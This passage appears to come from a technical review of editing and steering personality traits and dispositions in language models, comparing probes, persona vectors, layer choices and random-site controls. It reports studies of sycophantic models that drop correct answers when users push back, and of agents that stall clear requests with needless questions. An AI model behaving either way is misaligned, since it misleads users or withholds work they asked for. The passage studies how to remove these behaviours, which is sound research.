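The task in PersonalityEdit is to change a set of opinions rather than a trait. An edit that made the model neurotic about everything would count as a failure, because answers about other topics are supposed to stay the same. The paper states this narrower aim and contrasts it with work that shapes a model's personality at a general level. MEND learns about traits from the 1,600 training topics, but that knowledge is stored in the network that writes the edits. The edited model is only meant to have a new attitude to Arras. Even perfect results would support only the claim that opinions can be edited locally, much like the Coldplay case, and would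 not settle whether agreeableness can be.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, apply the same approach to moral behavior, citing the precision of fact editing as their reason. They replace the subject of a fact with a described scenario and the object with what the model does in it. Their formal objective requires every response outside the edited scenarios to stay the same. Yet they also report that edits can shift a model's "global moral alignment". They present this as a further capability of the method, but it is spillover if the edit was meant for one scenario.

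### When the prompt asks for another personality

*Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (Ju, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested PersonalityEdit's methods in a harder setting. The researchers instructed a model to answer with one trait and then tried to make it express another. MEND and IKE "fail catastrophically", with many success rates near zero. GPT-4's ratings of the target trait often barely rose, and sometimes fell.

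Extraversion was the exception. On Llama-2-7B-chat, MEND succeeded in 97 percent of attempts to turn neurotic answers extraverted and 94 percent of attempts to do the same with agreeable ones, but it failed in every attempt at the other four conversions. Ju and colleagues suggest that extraversion is an easier target because it lies between the other two traits in the model's middle layers. Alternatively, the classifier may have labeled nearly all of MEND's output as extraverted regardless of the target, which would produce the same pattern even if MEND had no control over personality.

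The trait may have changed despite these failures. A model with an edited disposition might still follow a prompt that conflicts with it, just as an agreeable person can play a villain when instructed to. IKE makes its edit in the prompt, so its test only shows which of two parts of the prompt has more influence. The failures still show that the personality a model expresses depends heavily on the rest of the context, so an edit tied to a topic controls only part of that personality.

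Ju and colleagues' own method does better by acting much more broadly. They train probes, simple classifiers that detect the trait from the model's hidden states. As the model writes each token, they adjust the hidden state at every layer where the probe doesn't yet detect the target trait. On the base version of LLaMA 3.1 8B, the method's average success rate was 44 percent, compared with 33 for IKE and 30 for MEND. But it turned neurotic answers into agreeable ones in fewer than 4 percent of cases on each of the three models tested.

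On one test, this broad intervention did less harm to a model's general knowledge than the alternatives did. The instruction-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 64.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before any change. It scored between 63.2 and 63.5 percent with Ju and colleagues' method, about 60 with IKE and about 59 with MEND. Acting on every layer and token therefore needn't ruin a model's general knowledge. But a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model made more agreeable in this way would still tell the user that Australia's capital is Canberra.

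## Where traits appear in a network

Edits to facts target a few MLP layers at one token. Researchers often describe traits as spread over many layers and tokens. If they are, a trait may lack the kind of site that a fact has under premise 1. Ju and colleagues assume that every layer encodes personality, so their method adjusts hidden states throughout the network. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also describes personality as distributed across layers, but its method controls personality by changing a single layer.

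These two approaches are compatible, because "encoded at a layer" can mean any of three things:

- **Readable:** a probe can tell from the layer's hidden state which trait the model is expressing.
- **Causal:** changing the layer's hidden state changes the trait in the model's output.
- **Stored:** the layer's own weights produce the signal for the trait, instead of passing on what earlier layers produced.

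A layer can be a place where a trait is detectable, where it can be steered, or where it is stored, and one of these can be true without the others. If the prompt contains the word "agreeable", a probe can detect that word in the first layer, before the network has done much processing. Steering adds a vector from outside the network, so the steered layer may have had no part in producing the trait before. Only storage concerns the weights, which locate-then-edit methods change.

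### How one contribution reaches many layers

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state and passes the sum on. Suppose that a trait corresponds to a direction $w$, and that a probe scores the hidden state by how far it extends along $w$. At layer $L$, the score is

$$w^\top h_i^{(L)} = w^\top h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} w^\top\left(a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}\right)$$

The score at each layer is therefore the sum of what that layer and the earlier ones have added along $w$. Suppose that only layer 10 of a 32-layer model adds anything in this direction, and that it adds 3 units. The score is then 0 through layer 9 and 3 from layer 10 to layer 32. Probes would detect the trait at 23 layers, though only layer 10 produced it.

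The same can happen across tokens, because attention can carry a signal from one word of an instruction to every word of the reply.

In real networks, later layers can cancel a signal, amplify it or move it to another direction. Even so, we should expect a signal to be readable at many layers whether it has one source or many. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to measure what each layer adds, or prevent particular layers from adding it, as Meng and colleagues did for facts when they froze the MLP outputs.

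### Reading traits from hidden states

Ju and colleagues trained a separate linear probe at each layer of 11 open models. They instructed each model to answer questions with extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism, and the probe had to identify which of the three the instruction had named. They measured its success by how much the hidden state $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

$$I(R \to Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

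Here $H(Y)$ is the probe's uncertainty without the hidden state, and $H(Y \mid R)$ is its uncertainty with it. The averages for three of the models were:

| Layers | LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 4–7 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 8–11 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| 12–15 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 16–19 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 20–23 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
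| 24–27 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.07 |

With three equally common labels, a probe's maximum score is the logarithm of 3. The paper defines the score with base-2 logarithms, which would make the maximum 1.58, but the scores level off at 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. This suggests that they were computed with natural logarithms. If so, the LLaMA probes reached about 38 percent of the maximum in the first four layers, 95 percent in layers 8 to 11, and practically all of it from layer 12 onward.

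The rise suggests that several layers help make the trait readable, at least to a linear probe. The plateau is much less informative, because once a probe identifies nearly every label, its score can't rise much further, however much or little the later layers add to the trait.

The labels also limit what the probes can show, because they record which trait the prompt told the model to express. A probe could succeed by detecting that instruction, even if the model doesn't have the trait. The paper describes the probed token as the last output token in one place and the last input token in another. If it was the last input token, the model hadn't yet begun to answer. Either way, the probes used one token per example, so they can't show how widely a trait is spread across tokens.

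Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, compared several token positions in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain each answer. This gave every character a score on each trait and a description in the character's own voice. They then put the descriptions into prompts with ten ordinary questions and recorded the hidden states at every layer. For each trait and layer, they used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the scores.

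They did this for the last token of the prompt, for the average over the prompt's tokens, and for the average over the reply's tokens. Directions for the same trait were reasonably well aligned across the three, and directions for different traits overlapped little. To test the directions on new material, the researchers gave the model adjectives that psychologists associate with high or low levels of each trait. The directions separated the high adjectives from the low ones most clearly in the middle to late layers.

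This is better evidence that traits are spread across tokens, since a similar direction could be read from both the prompt and the reply. But the prompt again described the personality, so the signal in the reply could have come from that description.

In the same study, the directions from the last prompt token separated the adjectives cleanly, but adding them to the hidden state didn't reliably change the model's answers. The directions from the average over the prompt worked better. When the model had to choose five of ten statements about itself, stronger steering moved its choices steadily from introverted to extraverted ones. A layer where a probe works well is therefore only a candidate for intervention, and the probe's direction may be the wrong one to add.

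### Fine-tuning a trait into the weights

None of this work changed any weights. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, did so by fine-tuning copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues that express a high or low level of one Big Five trait, with 10,000 dialogues for each. The training was effective: on a scale from 1 to 5, agreeableness went from 4.24 in the original model to 4.69 in the high version and 1.33 in the low one. The researchers then subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and called the difference a personality vector:

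$$\phi_p = \theta_p - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

The vector $\phi_p$ is made of weight changes, unlike the steering vectors in other studies, which are added to activations. When $\alpha\phi_p$ is added to the original weights, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the trait, and values above 1 make the trait stronger than it is in the fine-tuned model.

Sun and colleagues gave the original and fine-tuned models the same personality questions and compared their hidden states at each layer. The states became steadily less similar with depth, and for some traits the similarity dropped more sharply after about layer 16. The researchers interpret this as a sign that deeper layers encode more trait-specific features.

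The hidden states could also diverge more with depth because the residual stream carries changes from earlier layers into later ones. If fine-tuning had changed only layer 5, layer 6 would receive a different input and return a different output, even though its own weights were the same. Layer 7 would then receive the changes from both layers, and the hidden states could keep drifting apart all the way to the last layer. Growing divergence therefore doesn't show where the weights changed, much less where the original model stored anything.

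Sun and colleagues' vectors would allow a more direct test. A researcher could add the part of $\phi_p$ for one layer, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and measure the trait. The trait would have a compact site for weight edits if one layer's changes were enough to produce it, but not if every layer contributed a little, at least for changes found by this kind of training.

Their other results suggest that such a site might still not be where the trait is stored. When the researchers prompted the original model to show a trait, its hidden states closely resembled those of the model fine-tuned for that trait, with a cosine similarity above 0.90 throughout. They conclude that the original model could already represent the traits and that the vectors mainly bring them out. If so, fine-tuning may have changed what triggers a trait while leaving the weights that compute it mostly unchanged.

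The weight changes also contain more than the trait. Subtracting the vector for low extraversion lowered the model's extraversion score from 2.80 to 2.75, though it should have raised the score if the vector contained only the trait. Doing the same for each of the other four traits lowered that trait's score by more. The resulting models also conversed less naturally and tended to deny having feelings, which suggests that the vectors include general conversational habits from the training dialogues.

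On mathematics problems, the hidden states of the original and fine-tuned models did not differ significantly. So a change to the weights can affect how a model processes personality questions while having little effect on very different prompts. A fixed steering vector can't be selective in this way, because it shifts the hidden states by the same amount on every prompt.

### How persona vectors work

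*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind much of the evidence on control. Feng and colleagues used it for ten trait poles, the high and low ends of each Big Five trait, and describe the procedure as follows.

A language model first turns a description of the trait into five pairs of system prompts and 40 questions. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, while the researchers record its hidden states. They average the states over the responses in each group and subtract one average from the other. If $\bar{h}_r^{(l)}$ is the average hidden state over the tokens of response $r$ at layer $l$, the vector is

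$$v^{(l)} = \operatorname{mean}_{r \in \text{trait}}\ \bar{h}_r^{(l)} - \operatorname{mean}_{r \in \text{no trait}}\ \bar{h}_r^{(l)}$$

Because both groups answer the same questions, averaging removes most of what is specific to a single word or question and leaves the consistent differences between the groups. These should include the trait, but also anything else the contrasting prompts change, such as the length or formality of the answers.

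The average over a reply's tokens can't show which of them carry the trait. In a ten-token reply, a signal of strength 10 at one token and zero at the rest has the same average as a signal of strength 1 at every token. Steering then adds the vector across the reply, regardless of where the signal came from. A persona vector can therefore work whether the model computes the trait at a few decisive words or maintains it throughout the reply.

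The procedure yields one vector per layer, and the researchers keep the one that changes the trait most effectively. They use the other half of the questions for testing, and GPT-4.1-mini rates how strongly each answer expresses the trait on a scale from 0 to 100. Choosing a layer by its effect is sensible because tracing poorly predicted where facts are best edited. But the chosen layer is then a good place to intervene by construction, and the procedure doesn't test whether that layer's weights produce the trait.

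### Steering at one layer

Feng and colleagues compared five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same steering coefficient at each. The table gives the average score for all ten poles and the scores for three of them. The unsteered average is calculated from the individual scores they report:

| Layer steered | Average of ten poles | Outgoing | Careless | Self-interested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
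| None | 49.4 | 45.4 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 48.3 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 15.6 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 10.7 |
| 25 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 17.5 | 8.2 |

Layer 20 was the best of the five layers for eight of the ten poles. The other two, dependable and calm, scored above 93 without steering, so they had almost no room to rise, and their scores differed very little between layers.

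The average gain at layer 20 was 22 points, about three times the gain at layer 15 or 25. Carelessness accounts for much of this, but the gain at layer 20 is still clearly the largest when that trait is excluded. Self-interest hardly changed at any layer, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training.

These results show that steering one layer can strongly affect several traits, but they are weaker evidence that steering other layers can't. Hidden states and the differences between them tend to grow with depth, so the same coefficient may change the hidden state less at layer 5 than at layer 20. A fairer comparison would steer each layer as strongly as possible without degrading the text. The researchers also didn't compare steering at layer 20 with steering at several layers together.

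Frising and Balcells saw no systematic difference when they steered at different layers. They used a much larger model and found their directions differently, but their choice of token may matter more than either of these differences. They added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, which affected forced choices but had little visible effect on longer replies. A vector added at one token can influence later words only indirectly, so steering a long reply may require adding it repeatedly. Frising and Balcells instead suggest that the situation described in the prompt overrode the steering. When the prompt included a description of an extraverted character, steering had no effect even on the forced choices.

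The best layer may also differ between traits and between prompts. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) chose one layer for each trait and one for each prompt. To choose a trait's layer, they added a small amount of the trait's direction at each layer on neutral prompts and kept the layer where this most changed the model's next-token predictions. Steering at both layers, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, separated the high and low ends of the traits more than steering at either layer alone.

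This suggests that a single fixed layer isn't always enough for the best control. However, both methods select layers by how much the output changes, and almost any vector might change the output a lot at a sensitive layer. To show that a layer matters specifically for the trait, the researchers would need to find that random vectors of the same length have less effect there.

### One layer against many

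If a trait is spread over many layers, one might expect intervening at all of them to work best. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tested this with emotions and personality traits in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. In their most detailed comparison, on emotions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they added vectors either to layers 16 and 17, at a strength of 5 per layer, or to all layers, at 0.55 per layer.

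They measured how often open-ended answers expressed the intended emotion and how often the model chose that emotion in a multiple-choice question about its current state. The vectors came from two sources: GoEmotions, a collection of texts labeled by emotion, and EmoTranslate, which pairs neutral sentences with emotional versions. Each cell gives the result for the two layers first and for all layers second:

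| Source of the vector | Open-ended answers | Multiple-choice answers | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, all tokens | 73.2% / 68.5% | 98.6% / 74.3% | 3.2 / 1.6 |
| GoEmotions, last token | 58.0% / 47.1% | 51.4% / 10.0% | 2.5 / 3.0 |
| EmoTranslate, all tokens | 83.4% / 74.2% | 12.5% / 28.8% | 3.3 / 1.2 |
| EmoTranslate, last token | 72.7% / 72.9% | 20.0% / 1.2% | 3.9 / 3.7 |

Steering two layers did better than steering all layers in most of these comparisons. The last row is perhaps the most useful, because open-ended success and fluency were nearly equal there, but steering all layers still gave a much worse multiple-choice result.

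The total amount of steering also differed. The vectors had unit length, so the two-layer version added at most 10 units to the hidden state, while the 32-layer version could add up to 17.6 if the vectors pointed the same way. Every addition stays in the residual stream, so a late layer receives its own vector on top of nearly all the others. Some of the damage to fluency may therefore come from too much steering rather than steering in too many places. The researchers tried more than 15,000 configurations and chose layers 16 and 17 because these worked well.

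For personality, they report that steering a restricted window of layers toward or away from extraversion matched or surpassed the best prompt on two tests, one based on responses to situations and one on writing style. Steering all layers worsened the results on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire. Changing a trait therefore doesn't require intervening at every layer, and doing so can make control worse. Ju and colleagues changed personality by intervening at every layer, but they didn't compare this with intervening at one, so their success doesn't show that every layer was necessary.

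Banayeeanzade and colleagues also searched over layers and found that the best site for steering depends on the test. For emotions, steering at many of the middle layers, such as 8 to 17, worked for open-ended answers, but only layers 16 and 17 also worked for multiple-choice questions. A researcher who used only the multiple-choice test would conclude that the emotion has a narrow site, while one who used only open-ended answers would find a broad one. Personality traits might behave differently from these passing emotional states, but the result is a reason to distrust any location based on a single measure.

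### Spread in facts and in traits

The evidence on facts doesn't support the distinction that a fact occupies one layer and a trait many. Tracing rarely pointed to a single layer, and ROME worked at nearly every layer tested. Once the network has retrieved "Seattle" at the last token of "Space Needle", a probe at that token should also be able to read it at later layers, unless one of them removes it.

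Information about both traits and facts seems to build up over several layers and then remain available, so a spread over layers doesn't by itself distinguish them. For both, a successful intervention at one layer doesn't necessarily show that the information came from that layer.

The difference between facts and traits may be clearer across tokens. A fact's early site usually lies at one token. These studies don't show whether the same is true of traits, because none of them restored or removed a trait one token at a time. They read the trait from one chosen token or from an average over tokens, and they steered either one token or many. A trait's signal could plausibly be more persistent, since a trait has to influence the wording of a whole reply, while a fact may be needed only once. But that signal could still start at a few tokens and reach the others through attention.

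Probes can detect a trait at many layers, and their scores rise over several layers instead of jumping at one. This is weak evidence against a single storage site, because later probes can detect information that earlier layers added. Effective steering at one layer is stronger evidence, but for a different claim, that a trait can have a compact point of control even if many layers normally contribute to it. The direction that Zavattari and colleagues found for needless questions is another example of such a point.

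If adding a vector at one layer controls a trait, a weight edit confined to that layer could in principle do the same. Adding the same vector to a layer's output at every token is equivalent to adding a bias term to that layer. One could therefore store a persona vector permanently by changing or adding one parameter for each entry of the hidden state, far fewer than ROME changes when it updates a whole matrix.

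But because it would act on every prompt, it would run into the same dilemma as a ROME edit with a broad key.

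## Edits at located and random sites: toxicity, truthfulness and over-asking

Premise 2 was that the located site is the right place to edit. The evidence on facts counts against this, because Hase and colleagues found that a fact's trace barely predicts which layer is best to edit. The premise could still hold for dispositions, and researchers have tested three of them: toxicity, truthfulness and a habit of asking needless questions.

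The key comparison is a random-site control, which makes the same edit at randomly chosen components. If the random edits work as well as the located one, location can't be the reason the located edit worked.

### What a control has to match

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes edits to a few selected units in several models, meant to stop the models from repeating themselves endlessly. As a control, the researchers drew five random edits for each model before the evaluation. Most of these matched the selected edit in layers, number of units and direction of change. In four settings, the selected edit left fewer loops than any of the five random ones. In others, it did no better than chance. One model still looped in one of 48 texts after the selected edit, and four of the five random edits did at least as well.

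Five draws are not many. If location made no difference, the selected edit would still come first of six about one time in six.

A control also has to use the same kind of intervention as the claim it supports. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, looked for the attention heads behind a form of sycophancy in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user doubts it. They ran the model on a prompt with a doubting user, replaced one head's output with that head's output from a prompt with an agreeing user, and measured how much this reduced the model's tendency to apologize. About 4 percent of the heads had a notable effect, and disabling them reduced the rate of apologies from 100 to 18 percent.

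Training only those heads worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning or better, with little loss of general ability. But this comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right heads and how much from training only a few.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) repeats this procedure on a model with 576 heads and adds a random control. Setting 32 located heads to zero gave a sycophancy score of 0.43, compared with 0.59 for 32 random heads. The located heads therefore seem to contribute more to sycophancy than random heads do. To show that they are also better to train, the researchers would have to train 32 random heads as well.

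### Toxicity in GPT-2 XL

Das and colleagues selected about 1,298 prompts that look harmless but usually lead GPT-2 XL to write something toxic. They ran causal tracing on each prompt, using the most toxic phrase where the method normally uses the subject. For most prompts, the effects were strongest in the first six of the model's 48 layers.

They then used MEMIT to change what the model writes after these phrases. The new target was either the first word of a harmless continuation or a canned reply that declines to engage with provocative prompts. They edited one layer or several, choosing them from the traced layers, from the first 15 layers at random, or from the whole model at random. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, followed by the model's perplexity on the prompts, where lower is better for both:

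| Layers edited | Canned reply as target | Harmless first word as target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.86% / 78.2 | 62.86% / 78.2 |
| One, traced | 56.24% / 88.6 | 59.23% / 86.3 |
| One, random in first 15 | 54.10% / 91.9 | 58.12% / 90.2 |
| One, random | 47.53% / 88.1 | 58.17% / 90.3 |
| Several, traced | 53.42% / 105.6 | 57.40% / 98.9 |
| Several, random in first 15 | 37.37% / 133.0 | 57.73% / 133.0 |
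| Several, random | 28.61% / 106.1 | 45.78% / 129.0 |

With the canned reply, editing several random layers reduced toxicity by 34 percentage points, while editing the traced layers reduced it by only 9. The perplexities were almost identical, so on these two measures the traced layers were a worse place to edit.

The generated text gives a different impression. In one example, the model edited at random layers writes about a woman "trying to provoke provocative prompts with provocative prompts" and keeps repeating those words, which seem to come from the canned reply. The model edited at the traced layers continues the same prompt with a fluent story about a crowdfunding campaign. Perplexity doesn't reflect this difference because the researchers measured how well the model predicts the prompts, not the quality of its output.

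GPT-3.5 rated the coherence of continuations for 100 of the prompts. The score was 2.73 after edits to several random layers, 3.19 after edits to random early layers, and 3.29 after edits to traced layers. Toxicity rose in the same order, from 18 to 27 to 31 percent. A classifier is unlikely to rate repetitive nonsense as toxic, so some of the random edits' apparent success probably comes from broken text.

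Das and colleagues also tried deleting toxic associations. They reversed MEMIT's objective so that it lowers the probability of the first toxic word, and added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on a standard set of prompts. On the 100 prompts, deletion did better than editing:

| Method | Layers | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to canned reply | Random in first 15 | 27.25% | 133.0 | 3.19 |
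| Edit to canned reply | Traced | 31.27% | 105.6 | 3.29 |
| Deletion | Random in first 15 | 19.41% | 125.9 | 3.69 |
| Deletion | Traced | 22.25% | 102.4 | 3.82 |

Deletion at the traced layers left slightly more toxicity than deletion at random early layers, but it resulted in much lower perplexity and somewhat better coherence. This result is the study's best evidence for tracing. It is compatible with the finding that tracing was nearly useless for choosing where to erase a particular fact, because Das and colleagues used average traces to choose one set of layers for all prompts.

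The ranking of the methods may depend on the settings, though. When the researchers varied the strength of the penalty, editing did better than deletion at random early layers, reversing the order in the table. They averaged the results for single random layers over five runs but report no average for several layers, so the 28.61 percent may reflect one lucky draw.

The researchers tested the edits only on the prompts they had edited. Lower toxicity on those prompts could mean that the model has 1,298 new associations rather than a weaker disposition to write toxic text.

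Evidence from ordinary training also suggests that located components are only a small part of what has to change. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examines models trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. The researchers identified the 256 neurons whose outputs most resembled a direction for toxicity. In the original model, they set these neurons to their post-training activations and left everything else unchanged. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of the reduction in toxicity from training, depending on the model.

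### Truthfulness in Alpaca-7B

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested an intervention that seemed to show where a language model represents truthfulness. Earlier researchers had found that steering 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads made its answers more truthful, and that steering all the heads worked no better. Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment with Alpaca-7B, an open model, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions.

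They trained a probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each head, they subtracted the average output after false answers from the average after true ones. They then added a multiple of this difference to the head's output as the model wrote its answers.

They scored the answers by multiplying a truthfulness rating by an informativeness rating, so that a model couldn't get a high score by declining to answer. They also repeated the procedure with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The located heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

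This random-site control is confounded because the researchers used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the steering vectors. Where a probe can hardly distinguish true answers from false ones, the difference between their average activations is mostly noise, so the control used a bad vector at most random heads. The result shows that this way of calculating a vector works better at the located heads, but not that those heads are better places to intervene.

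### Comparing the best edit at each site

A fair comparison uses the best edit that each site allows. If $E(s)$ is the set of all edits confined to site $s$, the value of the site to an editor is

$$V(s) = \max_{e \in E(s)} \text{score}(e)$$

The score of any particular edit is only a lower bound on the best score possible at that site. Suppose a simple steering vector scores 0.6 at the located heads and 0.4 at random heads, but the best possible edit scores 0.8 at both. The steering vector's scores would make the located heads look special, even though the best edit works equally well at random heads.

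No one can check every possible edit, so Wang and Veitch approximated the best one by training. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If $o$ is the combined output of a layer's 32 heads and $W$ is the matrix that writes this output to the residual stream, the edited layer writes

$$Wo + (a^\top o)\,Wb$$

The learned vector $b$ sets the direction of the change, and $a^\top o$, where $a$ is also learned, sets its strength for each token. To confine the edit to certain heads, the researchers kept the entries of $b$ for all other heads at zero. The change to $W$ is $Wba^\top$, an outer product of two vectors like ROME's update.

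The training used pairs of a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$. For each pair, it minimized

$$\left[\log\left(\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} \Big/ \frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\pi$ gives the edited model's. The edit should make the true answer more probable relative to the false one, but only by a set amount. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target for the logarithm is 5, so the ratio between the two probabilities should grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. The limit is meant to keep the edit from changing more than necessary.

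Trained edits at the 16 located heads did far better than the original steering vectors and about as well as training all the heads. But trained edits at the same random heads that had failed before were often just as good, which weakens what would otherwise be excellent evidence that the located heads control truthfulness.

The researchers then trained edits at 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five of them matched the result of training all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If those 24 are typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would be enough by themselves. That would also explain the success of the random sets, because a set of 16 would contain at least one such head about 98 percent of the time:

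$$1 - \left(\tfrac{19}{24}\right)^{16} \approx 0.98$$

Location still matters somewhat, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not work as well, but the probes did not identify the five that did.

### What the trained edits leave open

As with fine-tuning on facts, training can make a head produce an output it would never have produced otherwise, so the result doesn't show that the located heads play no part in truthfulness in the unedited model. They kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which Wang and Veitch take as a sign that these heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes. But someone choosing where to edit needs to know what an edit at a given site can achieve.

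The "single head" edits are also not fully confined to one head, because the restriction applies to $b$ but not to $a$. The strength of the change can therefore depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at a random head could in principle use information about truthfulness from a located head in the same layer.

Results from other trained behaviors suggest that this matters little. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained LoRAs on 18 language models and split what each LoRA added into a constant part, which is the average across inputs, and a part that varies with the input. For traits such as answering in a certain language or persona, the constant part alone kept 88 percent of the improvement. If truthfulness is similar, an edit needs little information from other heads.

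More importantly for behavioral locality, the main score measures only truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA questions. Two edits with the same score could have very different effects on arithmetic or translation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the located heads are not the one right place to change truthfulness in this model, but it is not evidence against their being a safer place to change it.

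### Steering away from needless questions

Zavattari and colleagues studied agents that receive a one-line task and a list of three items. In their example, a user asks the agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft, although only one is addressed to Sam. They paired each clear request with an ambiguous one that has the same wording but comes with different items, so the agent should ask. A good edit must remove the needless questions and keep the useful ones.

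The researchers needed to compare cases where a model answered a clear request with a needless question to cases where it acted, so they could study only models that did both. Five of the 13 model families they considered qualified. Four of these asked needless questions 84 to 90 percent of the time, and Phi-4 did so 36 percent of the time.

They trained a probe at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would ask or act. The probe gives a direction $d$ of length 1. They then changed how far the hidden state $h$ extends along $d$, and nothing else:

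$$h' = h + (t - d^\top h)\,d$$

This sets the hidden state's position along $d$ to $t$. In the milder version, $t$ was the average position when the model acted. In the stronger version, $t$ was past that average by the distance between the asking and acting averages. With hypothetical averages of 4 when the model asked and 1 when it acted, $t$ would be 1 in the milder version and −2 in the stronger one.

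They chose the layer and strength on training examples and tested them once on new ones:

| Model | Layer steered | Depth in network | Questions turned into actions, stronger version | Milder version | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 | 78% | 97% | 20% | 0 of 74 |
| gemma-2-2b | 21 of 26 | 81% | 83% | 12% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 | 66% | 72% | 20% | 0 of 79 |
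| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 | 55% | 95% | 16% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 22 of 40 | 55% | 100% | 75% | 0 of 24 |

At other layers, random directions changed at most one of 74 responses. The researchers ran this control only in the milder version, so it is fairer to compare it with the 12 to 75 percent in the second-to-last column. Even that comparison is unequal, because the two groups have nearly the same average position along a random direction, so the procedure hardly moves the hidden state. As the researchers acknowledge, the control rules out an effect of the procedure itself, but not the possibility that an equally large push in many other directions would also work.

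The evidence about depth is better. In Qwen, the stronger version changed 97 percent of responses at layer 28 and 23 percent at layer 24, but none at layers 12 or 20. In Phi-4, it changed every response at any layer from 22 to 34. Steering therefore depends on the site, although the site can span many layers and its depth differs between models.

Another control shows that the probe's direction doesn't always change the most responses. The researchers computed a "style" direction from the difference between prompts that tell the model always to ask and prompts that tell it never to ask. On Gemma, the milder version of this direction changed all 76 responses, compared with nine for the probe's direction. On Qwen, it changed five of 74, and the probe's direction changed 15.

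### Knowing that a request is clear

Zavattari and colleagues trained a second probe to detect whether a request was ambiguous. In every family except Phi-4, the probe showed that the models represented the clear requests as clear even when they asked a question, which suggests that they weren't asking because they mistook those requests for ambiguous ones.

The researchers tested whether this representation affects whether Qwen and gemma ask a question or act. Shifting it further toward "the request is clear" removed at most one of 74 questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma. Shifting it toward "the request is ambiguous" in cases where the model had acted produced almost no new questions, although there were only 25 such cases. The information can therefore be read from the representation, but it has almost no causal effect on the decision.

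The information is still useful for deciding when to steer. The researchers steered Qwen only when one probe indicated a clear request and the other indicated that the model was about to ask a question. Over three runs of 200 new cases, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, while only two to four of about 93 useful questions were lost. Telling the model in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made the problem worse.

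On gemma, the style direction did better than the probe's direction in this setup too. The researchers conclude that the selectivity comes from the rule for when to steer, and that the best direction depends on the model.

### Training the correction into the weights

Steering with such a rule requires running probes alongside the model. To see if fine-tuning could make the correction permanent, Zavattari and colleagues trained two LoRAs per model on the same corrected examples. One could change only a band of layers around the located site, and the other could change all layers. In Qwen, the band was layers 24 to 31, and its LoRA had 3.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 15 million for the all-layer LoRA.

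They fixed four requirements in advance. The edit had to at least halve the number of interventions by a simulated overseer and the overseer's total burden. It could remove no more than ten of about 100 useful questions, and it could lower the score on a short test of general abilities by no more than five points. These are the results, with three runs for every model except gemma, which had one:

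| Model | Runs passed, located band | Reason for failures | Runs passed, all layers | Reason for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | Lost 11 to 14 useful questions |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | Never asked | 1 of 1 | – |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | Lost 12 to 15 useful questions | 3 of 3 | – |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | Lost 51 to 92 useful questions | 2 of 3 | Lost 15 useful questions |
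| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | Burden fell too little; one run also lost 11 useful questions | 3 of 3 | – |

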